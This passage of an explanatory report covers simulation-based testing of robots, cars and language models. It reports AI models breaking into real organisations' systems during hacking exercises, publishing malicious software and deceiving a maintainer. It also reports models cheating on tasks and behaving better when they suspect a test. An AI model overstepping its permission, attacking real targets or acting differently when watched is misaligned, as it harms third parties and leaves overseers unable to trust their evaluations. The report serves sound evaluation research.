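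The researchers then altered successful movements by different amounts, carried them out to see which failed, and trained the model on the results. The share of failures rated as successes fell to between 30% and 43% across four versions of the model. On a physical arm moving a cup, the share of failing attempts for which the model predicted something resembling success fell from 90% to 33%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the model's ratings of successful and failing actions was 0.124 after training on altered movements, compared with 0.014 after training on the same number of failures from ordinary policy runs.

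This remedy is promising, but it can make some errors more common. In the simulated tasks, one retrained version wrongly rated 38% of successful attempts as failures, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures. Developers therefore have to check both kinds of mistake. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their repaired models rank policies better.

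As with insulin controllers, the problem is worse if a developer trains a policy in the same simulator that later tests it. If the world model shows an object rising whenever the gripper closes within a centimetre of it, the policy's simulated success rate can approach 100% while its real success rate stays near zero. Choosing the version with the highest simulated score from among many carries a milder form of this risk, because that version may be the one whose score is most inflated by the world model's errors.

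The high correlations found by Jeon and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues don't rule this out, because their policies came from a public leaderboard and had not been trained to do well in the world models that scored them. Adding an automated judge gives a policy something else to exploit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model they used to penalise faults receives only images, so it may reward a physically wrong grasp that looks right when the gripper hides the object. A developer who trains a policy in a world model can keep a separate simulator for testing, but two world models trained on the same successful demonstrations may share errors. A safer check is to run the final policy on a real robot, including in some of the situations where its simulated results improved most.

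## Using surrogates to search for failures

Even a faithful simulator reveals a failure only if testers run a scenario that causes it. Choosing scenarios at random rarely works, because most are harmless and a detailed simulation can take minutes. Testers therefore use a fast surrogate to predict which scenarios are dangerous, and run the detailed simulation on those. This usually finds more failures in the same computing time. But if the search finds none, that result is only as reliable as the surrogate's predictions for the scenarios testers didn't simulate.

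### The search loop

Suppose a developer wants to know when a car with automatic braking will hit a pedestrian. Three numbers describe each scenario: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian steps out. The developer runs a few dozen random scenarios in a detailed simulator and records how close the car comes to the pedestrian in each. They fit a surrogate to predict this closest distance from the three numbers, so the surrogate approximates the car and the simulator together.

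A search program proposes thousands of new scenarios, often by combining and slightly altering the most dangerous ones so far. The surrogate scores them almost instantly, and the developer runs only the most dangerous-looking ones in the detailed simulator or on a track. The developer then refits the surrogate to the new results and repeats the loop until the budget runs out. Recording the distance helps more than recording only hits and misses, because it shows which changes bring a scenario closer to a hit.

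Nejati and colleagues compared an ordinary search with one that used a surrogate to pick out dangerous regions, testing both on two driving systems. In the same time, the surrogate-assisted search found 1.8 times as many distinct failures in an emergency-braking system and 2.7 times as many in a self-parking system. They counted failures as distinct if the scenarios differed in at least one input value, so two collisions at almost the same speed counted as two failures. The figures are therefore better evidence that the search finds many failures than that it finds many kinds of failure.

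A developer may also want to know where safe operation ends. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, direct the search towards regions that contain both safe and dangerous scenarios, so that the tests trace the boundary between them. At random points early in the search, their program drops this preference so that it doesn't spend all its tests on the first boundary it finds.

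Most surrogates predict a result directly from a scenario's settings. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a world model on the log of an AI agent's own training. The model predicts step by step what the agent will do and what will happen next, so it replaces both the agent and the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs to check its proposals, *DreamTest* found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best rival method on three tasks.

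They also noticed a flaw in earlier evaluations. An agent improves during training, so the finished agent may pass a scenario that was logged as a failure earlier. When they reran 4,547 parking scenarios with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures. A surrogate trained on such a log therefore partly predicts the failures of earlier versions of the agent. Surrogates can also be inaccurate on a new task. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a drone-testing method that won a competition in 2024 and 2025 and came second in 2026, but its surrogate's predictions transferred poorly to missions with different flight paths.

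### Importance sampling

A search produces a list of failures but no failure rate, because it picks dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur in traffic. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let P(x) be the frequency of scenario x in ordinary traffic. The crash rate is a sum over all scenarios:

crash rate = Σ P(crash | x) × P(x)

Testers can draw their scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), that favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

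crash rate = Σ [P(crash | x) × P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

This is the average value of the bracketed term when scenarios are drawn from q. Testers estimate it by running n such scenarios, adding up P(x)/q(x) for every test that ends in a crash, and dividing by n.

Suppose hard cut-ins, in which another car swerves into the lane just ahead, make up 0.1% of traffic and cause a crash 10% of the time, while other traffic causes no crashes. The true crash rate is then 1 in 10,000. The testers draw half of their 1,000 tests from hard cut-ins, 500 times their share of traffic, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. They can expect 50 crashes, which would give an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, equal to the true rate. The number of crashes has a standard deviation of about 7, so the estimate has a relative error of about 14%.

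| Testing plan | Tests | Expected crashes | Weight of each crash | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 316% |
| Ordinary traffic | 526,000 | 53 | 1 | 14% |
| Half hard cut-ins | 1,000 | 50 | 0.002 | 14% |
| All hard cut-ins | 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 9% |

The last plan looks best, but it would never reveal that ordinary traffic also contained a danger.

The surrogate is used to choose q. Because the outcomes still come from the tested car, a poor choice makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a crash can happen. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *Towards Affordable On-track Testing for Autonomous Vehicle*, recommended using a surrogate to plan the tests and real outcomes for the final estimate, unless the tests cost too much. In 5 of their 5,000 simulated lane changes, the two vehicles came within two metres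 of each other. The surrogate predicted 3 or 4 of these, depending on its settings, with no false alarms. Counting its predictions instead of the outcomes would have underestimated the rate by 20% to 40%.

### A danger the surrogate misses

If a second dangerous scenario, such as a motorcycle passing between lanes, is as common as a hard cut-in and causes a crash as often, the true rate doubles to 2 in 10,000. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that this scenario is safe and the testers never sample it, their estimate stays at 1 in 10,000. The calculated error is still about 14%, so the results don't show that the estimate is half the true rate. Running more tests without the motorcycle scenario would make the testers more confident in their estimate but wouldn't correct it.

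Leaving the motorcycle in the ordinary half of the tests, at its natural frequency, hardly helps. There is about a 95% chance that it causes no crash in 1,000 tests, in which case the estimate is again about half the true rate. In the other 5% of cases, a single motorcycle crash, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to roughly ten times the true rate. The method is unbiased because these errors balance out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the tests once will get an estimate that is either much too low or much too high.

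*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a version of this result, in which the estimate is probably far too low even though its apparent error is small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that testers who can't see inside the system may be unable to find every important failure region.

### Correcting the surrogate during the tests

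Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, introduced a way to correct a faulty surrogate as results come in. Their surrogate replaces the system under test. It is a standard formula for how a human driver follows the car ahead, and they use it to build a library of scenarios that are both fairly common and dangerous for this generic driver. The tested car will have different weaknesses, which the dissimilarity function describes:

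f(x) = P(crash of tested car | x) − P(crash of surrogate | x)

Where f is 1, the tested car crashes and the surrogate does not, so the library may leave out a scenario that belongs in it. Where f is −1, tests are wasted on a scenario that the car handles well. Each test of the car gives one value of f, and a Gaussian process, which analysts also use for the discrepancy term in calibration, estimates f for untested scenarios. Because f changes abruptly at the edge of a dangerous region, the method first estimates where the car and the surrogate differ and then by how much. It adds the estimate to the surrogate's prediction, rebuilds the library and chooses the next test where a remaining error would reduce precision the most.

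The experiment varied the gap and the speed difference between two cars when one cut in front of the other. The frequencies came from 414,770 real cut-ins. Estimating the crash rate to within 20% took 190,000 tests when sampling from ordinary traffic, 2,090 with a fixed library and 121 with the corrected library.

The tested car was also simulated, using another car-following formula with automatic emergency braking. The researchers could therefore compare the learned f with the truth in all 3,420 scenarios, which would be impractical with a physical car. The first 100 of the 121 tests improved the surrogate, and only the last 21 measured the crash rate. Twenty-one tests can be enough because, with a nearly perfect surrogate, almost every test drawn from the library ends in a crash and has the same weight. The estimate then comes mostly from the surrogate's predictions of which scenarios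 are dangerous.

The estimate will leave out any dangerous region that the map misses. To guard against this, the method runs some tests at random outside the library, including about 25 of the first 50. If the missing region covered 1% of the scenarios outside the library, all 25 tests would miss it about 78% of the time.

### Testing with a handful of runs

A regulator or an outside tester may be able to run even fewer tests. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses four surrogate vehicles that drive differently to choose a fixed set of 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins in advance. The program searches for the set that minimises the largest error across the four surrogates. A neural network learns from the surrogates which scenarios are alike, and each test is weighted by the share of traffic that resembles it. Most of the chosen tests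 lie near the edges of the surrogates' crash regions, where a new vehicle's behaviour is hardest to predict.

On three other simulated vehicles, the average error in the crash rate was 20% to 31% with ten tests and 13% to 23% with twenty. This is impressive, since ten random cut-ins would almost always produce no crash. However, a tester would use only one set of tests, and about 1% of the ten-test sets gave an error above a threshold that ranged from 36% to 60%, depending on the vehicle.

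The method also bounds the error, but only for a vehicle whose crash probabilities are a weighted average of the surrogates'. For ten tests, the bound was about 1.5 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins, and the errors for all 1,000 artificial mixtures of the surrogates were within it. The average errors for the three tested vehicles were about 1.4 to 4 times the bound, even though these vehicles used the same driving formula as the surrogates with different settings. The error could be even larger for a commercial car that works quite differently.

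### A real car in virtual traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports tests of a physical car in virtual traffic. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, drove around two test tracks while a computer simulated the other drivers.

Most of the time, the virtual cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, with a learned probability, and importance sampling weights any crash that follows. The network is hard to train because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data, leaving a "dense" set of critical ones.

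In a simulation of a two-lane highway, this reduced the number of tests needed from 190 million to about 91,000. On the physical tracks, the crash rate estimates reached the chosen precision after 156 and 117 tests. The researchers calculated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

The study calls its estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in simulated ordinary traffic. If the virtual drivers differ from real ones, both the estimates and that rate may be wrong in the same way. In the fully simulated experiment, the researchers could check the method against about 234 million tests in simulated ordinary traffic. They also found that one variant of their training method underestimated the crash rate. Nobody could run 25 million track tests, so the physical car's estimated crash rate has not been checked this way.

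### Choosing between two simulators

A search can also choose which simulator to use for each scenario. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired fast, simple driving simulators with slow, detailed ones. They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on a pass or a failure. During the search, a scenario runs in the simple simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the detailed one. The classifier's task is easier than an ordinary surrogate's because it doesn't have to predict how the car will behave.

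Over three driving scenarios, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator for the same amount of time, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a conventional surrogate. In a cut-in scenario, searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 610 tests each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

Sorokin and colleagues credit the improvement to the classifier, but their results suggest the classifier explains only part of it. In a highway scenario, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. The random version must therefore have found about 36 failures per search, still more than twice the 16 found with the detailed simulator alone.

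They also took a sample of the scenarios that had been filtered out because they passed in the simple simulator, and ran them in the detailed one. In two of the three driving scenarios, 20% and 16% of these failed. Errors of this size are unsurprising, since a predicted agreement of 0.8 leaves a one in five chance of disagreement. They matter little to a team looking for faults to fix, but would be serious for a team that counted the passes as evidence of safety. The study also judged failures only by the detailed simulator, so it can't show how many would happen on a road.

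### Search and human adversaries

Automated search has clear advantages over human adversaries. It can run all night, repeat the same test on the next version of the software and, with importance sampling, estimate how often a failure will occur. It can also coordinate several attackers in ways that would be difficult and dangerous for people to stage. In one simulated crash from the 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, one car cut in ahead of the tested car, another moved across from behind on the left and a third accelerated from behind on the right.

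But a search covers only the possibilities its designers have encoded. The cut-in studies vary two numbers. The 2023 study varies the traffic and the shape of the road, and mostly leaves out weather, road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks. None of these searches will try a lorry carrying traffic lights, however long they run. A human tester might think of it, and might also notice a problem that nobody had defined as a failure. For example, a program that checks only for near-collisions could miss a car stopping in the fast lane for no reason.

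The definition of failure can also misdirect a search. When Nejati and colleagues tested the self-parking system, they measured the pedestrian's distance from the front of the car so that the search would favour realistic collisions in which the front hits the pedestrian.

None of these studies gave human testers the same system and budget, so they can't show whether their methods find more failures than human testers do. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) examines a related choice, between testing high-risk scenarios and driving ordinary miles, and finds that neither is always better. The open questions it lists include when to stop testing and how much risk remains.

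Whether automated search finds failures better than human adversaries do probably depends on what causes the remaining failures. If they come from unusual combinations of things the simulator already varies, an automated search should find them faster than people would. If they involve something missing from the simulator, the search can't find them. People can then add what is missing, such as a lorry with adjustable speed and position, and let the search explore it. Developers can divide the work in a similar way for chatbots, since an attack that works on one language model sometimes works on another. Automated search is therefore a good addition to human adversaries, but there is little basis for using it to replace them.

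### Failures that recur, and failures the search missed

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) points out that the scenarios in which a simulated system fails may never happen in the real world. Recorded traffic can help testers recognise scenarios that are too rare to matter, but it is a poor guide to events that nobody has recorded. A realistic scenario may also cause a failure in simulation but not in the real car, and only a physical test can show this. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, most of the simulated failures recurred.

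Even if every simulated failure recurred on the track, the search might have missed many others. To estimate how many, testers also have to run a random sample of the scenarios it classified as safe. Suppose there are 10,000 of these and the real car would fail in 50. If a team runs 100 of them on a track, it has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so as many as 300 of the 10,000 scenarios could still be failures. Sorokin and colleagues could check for missed failures because they did their reruns in a simulator.

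## Whether the tested system behaves the same in simulation

Unlike a braking system, a language model may detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently. It processes everything the test presents, and a suspiciously convenient file or a stilted email can be enough for it to treat the situation as possibly staged.

### Suspecting a test and suspecting a simulation

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Simulation awareness is its belief, true or false, that its surroundings are simulated. A model can have either without the other. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may correctly believe that the network is simulated without suspecting that anyone is checking whether it follows the rules.

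*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that these beliefs tend to distort results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave unusually well, so testers underestimate how often it would misbehave in use. They may overestimate this if the model thinks nobody around it is real, because it may then do things it would not do to real people.

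Researchers usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it believes it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats such remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, because models don't always write it down. Researchers can also ask a model to tell test transcripts from real ones. Its accuracy is probably closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not check for one while it works.

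A model's awareness that it is being tested is hard to study when the model doesn't write it down, because nobody knows when it occurs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognises a test, but never to mention the test in words. The sign shows researchers when the model has recognised a test, but a program that searches the text for suspicion doesn't flag it.

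A model can undermine a test just by writing that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model voiced this suspicion so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

### How an automated audit works

Many tests of a model's conduct now use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, gets a short description of a scenario, such as the tested model handling email for a company that is hiding a fraud. The auditor writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and decides what tools are available. When the tested model tries to open a file, the auditor invents the contents, because no file exists. The auditor can usually rewind the conversation and try something else, for instance if the tested model writes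 that a document looks fake. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for misconduct.

Testers can therefore try out a dangerous situation without building any of it, but the auditor has to keep an entire invented office consistent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that without enough guidance, the auditor may invent suspiciously convenient tools or give obviously fake results. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which modified Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

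To find out what lets models recognise a test, the researchers separated the task from its surroundings. They summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code and had the modified Petri simulate the same tasks. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task gave a model an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, the models could tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones.

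Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, because few developers yet give models such high-stakes work. They add that if the same tasks were as common in real use, the tasks would raise the same suspicion there, and the test would still be representative. This defence is reasonable for tasks models already do. But when no model has yet been given a job in real use, a model is right to suspect a test, and its behaviour may change once the job becomes routine.

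The case study found no sabotage by any of its four models. However, one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering. The absence of sabotage by this model is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the model had not suspected a test.

### Making audits harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's audits more realistic. They measured realism by showing the tested model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.

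In their main method, the tested model helps write its own test. Before each of its turns, the auditor drafts an action, such as the contents of a file. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks whichever version looks more like real use. In the version below, the auditor starts with four drafts and revises each twice, and the four results then compete in a knockout.

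| Tested model | Audits judged more realistic, ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These are clear improvements, but all four models still recognised most of the audits. Some of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, because the real transcripts were ordinary chats and the audits contained ethical dilemmas. The researchers therefore simulated 50 real coding tasks and compared each simulation with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither this method nor running the model inside real coding software raised the figure to 20%. The older models in AISI's case study were much worse at telling matched tasks apart. Newer models may be better at it, although the two studies used different simulators and transcripts.

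Making the audits more realistic also moved them away from their purpose. For example, an auditor can make a scenario about fraud more believable by leaving out the fraud. GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely they followed the intended scenario, while the other models' audits fell less. The critic caused most of this drift. GPT-5.5 considered the audit's purpose in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism also improved in scenarios that kept to their purpose, so the gains did not come only from abandoning the test.

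The more realistic audits also found different misconduct. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 typically faced an openly harmful request and refused it. In the realistic ones, it went along with harm hidden inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored better than before. Much of its earlier misconduct had been drastic action that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits did not create the situations that triggered it. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage almost to zero. An unrealistic audit can therefore miss misconduct or produce misconduct that would not otherwise occur, and a developer can't correct for both with one adjustment.

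A model that criticises its own test could in principle steer the audit towards situations it handles well, though the researchers saw no sign of this. Replaying recorded conversations avoids this risk. Williams and colleagues found that three measures of evaluation awareness in replays stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) offers some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test, though a model may also recognise a test and behave no differently. Alt gave six models household and laboratory tasks in which following a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm, such as clearing a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. The settings ranged from chat questions about an imagined robot to continuous control of a simulated arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely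 in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. The other two models whose full reasoning Alt could read also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

If this holds more widely, simulated tests will make robots look safer than they are. But the settings may explain part of the difference. Models suspected a test in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer and only 6% of those with continuous control, where unsafe actions were about twice as common. Alt doubts that suspicion has a systematic effect. In one episode, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and mixed two chemicals that together give off chlorine gas.

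*CheatBench* (2026), a set of tasks on which AI agents can cheat, found the opposite pattern. Agents that voiced suspicion, including suspicion that a shortcut might be bait, cheated 74.6% of the time, while the others cheated 62.3% of the time. This may be because an agent that has found a shortcut has more opportunity to cheat and more reason to be suspicious.

Comparisons like these can't show whether suspicion causes the behaviour. Experiments that change a model's internal state are better suited to finding out. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, which changed how it responded to harmful requests. Suspicion can therefore affect behaviour, but testers can't assume the size or direction of the effect in a new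 model.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In the summer of 2026, several models made the reverse mistake and treated real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic said at the time that the models had believed the real targets were part of the exercise.

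In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the session with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual results without the rest of the session, were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

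Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged access. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company was years old, the model still acted against it in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. This model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, so even a perfectly realistic simulation could give the wrong result if it left permission less clear than it would be in real use.

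UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AISI gave several models hacking exercises, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. It had described the people it targeted as simulated. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

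### Re-creating the incident

In a study published in November, Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the situation to find out how far that mistaken belief explained the attack. Long-running agents periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue while another model simulated the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

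After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it continued attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to replace tests of what a model does with questions about what it would do.

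The researchers also found 15 kinds of faulty argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. One argument was that dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial, even though Mythos 5 was released in June 2026.

They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of the re-creation because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results. They included it in a separate test of eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises. In 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other six. A method that works on most current models may therefore stop working on later ones.

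In the same test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's later models did so much less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

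### Harmless role-play or evidence about real use

When a model correctly recognises a simulation and then misbehaves, it may be playing along, since nobody can get hurt, just as nobody dies when someone shoots a character in a video game. Anthropic's simulation of its own incident gives this interpretation some support. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of those runs, the model had written that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. Anthropic accepts that this is less worrying if the simulation was recognisable as one.

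Testers may also have produced the misbehaviour themselves. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers often see no misbehaviour at first and adjust a scenario until some appears. The final scenario shows that the model can misbehave, but how often it does so partly reflects how hard the researchers searched.

AISI nevertheless recommends treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model recognised the simulation. Its main reason is that models have also claimed that real people were simulated, and then acted on that claim. OpenAI's models occasionally voiced similar suspicions during real coding tasks, so a model that calls its surroundings simulated may well be wrong.

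Even a model that can usually tell simulations from real tasks may misbehave in real tasks that it mistakes for simulations. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model recognises 90% of simulations and wrongly labels 1% of real tasks as simulated. If it does 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are simulations, it will label 90 simulations and 99 real tasks as simulated, so more than half of the tasks it labels as simulated will be real. If it misbehaves in 30% of the tasks it thinks are simulated, and never when it believes the people are real, it will misbehave in about 30 of the 9,900 real tasks.

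In AISI's report *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It often wrote that it should treat its surroundings as real in case they were, but did not consistently hold back afterwards. It also claimed to see errors in the simulation that weren't there, for example after counting 63 characters in a 64-character code. Some of its remarks about simulation may therefore have been excuses for its actions rather than their cause.

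They also point out that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real. This shows that Astra failed to follow instructions, but not that it would knowingly harm a real person. Clearer instructions also made the attacks much less frequent. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early tests, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

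AISI's argument is strongest for Mythos 5, which attacked in simulation and had already acted in much the same way against real people. It is weaker for Astra, which was usually correct when it believed its surroundings were fake. For both models, the evidence comes from hacking exercises, and much of it relies on written reasoning that may not reflect why the model acted. The evidence justifies investigating the misconduct and restricting the model's access in the meantime, but it does not show how often the misconduct happens in ordinary use.

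To estimate that rate, a developer would need to know how often the model mistakes real surroundings for simulated ones, and whether that mistake changes its behavior. The rate in ordinary coding tasks probably underestimates the rate in tasks the model can't finish within the rules, since that is when Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion. Adding signs of reality to a simulation has limited benefit, because a model that has already decided its surroundings are fake can dismiss those signs too.

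## Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

A developer can correct for a simulator's average error without knowing what causes it. They run the same cases in reality and in simulation, measure the average gap between the results, and use it to correct a much larger set of simulated results. The gap reflects every cause of error, from wrong friction to a system that behaves better because it has recognised the simulation. The method can greatly reduce the amount of real testing needed when the simulator predicts individual results well, but rare failures remain nearly as hard to measure as before.

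### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

In a paired test, the developer runs the same case once in reality and once in simulation. Suppose a robot attempts 100 randomly chosen tasks and succeeds at 70 in reality and 80 in simulation. The developer then simulates 10,000 more tasks chosen the same way, and the robot succeeds at 82% of them. The simulator was 10 points too generous on the pairs, so the corrected estimate is 72%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference:

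estimate = average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one set of tests to another. For the 100 real results alone, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. For the corrected estimate, it depends mainly on how often the two results in a pair disagree. Suppose 14 pairs disagree, with the robot succeeding only in simulation in 12 of them and only in reality in 2. The differences have a variance of 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, which gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. To get the same standard error without the simulator, the developer would need about 160 real tests.

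If 30 pairs disagree, 20 one way and 10 the other, the simulator's average error is still 10 points and the estimate is still 72%. But the variance of the differences rises to 0.29 and the standard error to 5.4 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. With these success rates, the break-even point is 22 disagreements.

### Weighting the simulator

The developer can avoid this loss by giving the simulator less weight. The weighted estimate is

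estimate = real average + λ × (average of the extra simulations − simulated average on the pairs)

With λ = 1, the estimate is again 70 + (82 − 80) = 72. The robot did slightly worse in simulation on the 100 paired tasks than on the other 10,000, which suggests that the 100 were a little harder than usual, so the estimate is higher than the real result of 70. If tasks that are harder in reality aren't also harder in simulation, this adjustment only adds noise.

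This technique is called control variates. When simulations are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance between real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones.

| Disagreeing pairs | Correlation | Standard error, λ = 1 | Best λ | Estimate, best λ | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.65 | 3.6 points | 0.75 | 71.5% | 3.5 points |
| 30 | 0.22 | 5.4 points | 0.25 | 70.5% | 4.5 points |

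With n pairs and N extra simulations, the best weight gives an estimate whose variance is 1 − ρ² × N/(N + n) times that of the real-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across individual cases. As N grows, this factor falls towards 1 − ρ². Each paired test is therefore worth at most about 1.3 ordinary real tests when the correlation is 0.5, about 5 when it is 0.9, and about 50 when it is 0.99. Researchers report correlations above 0.9 for robot world models, but these compare the average scores of whole policies, so they don't show how much real testing such a model would save.

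The developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this can add more error than the simulations remove. For data that follow a bell curve, the weighted estimate is more accurate than real tests alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Pass-or-fail results don't follow a bell curve, but as a rough guide, a simulator with a correlation of 0.22 would improve the estimate slightly with 100 pairs and make it worse with 20. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a narrower margin even when the simulations have made the estimate worse. Setting the weight on one half of the pairs and applying it to the other half avoids this false confidence, but raises the threshold.

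### Savings with robots and cars

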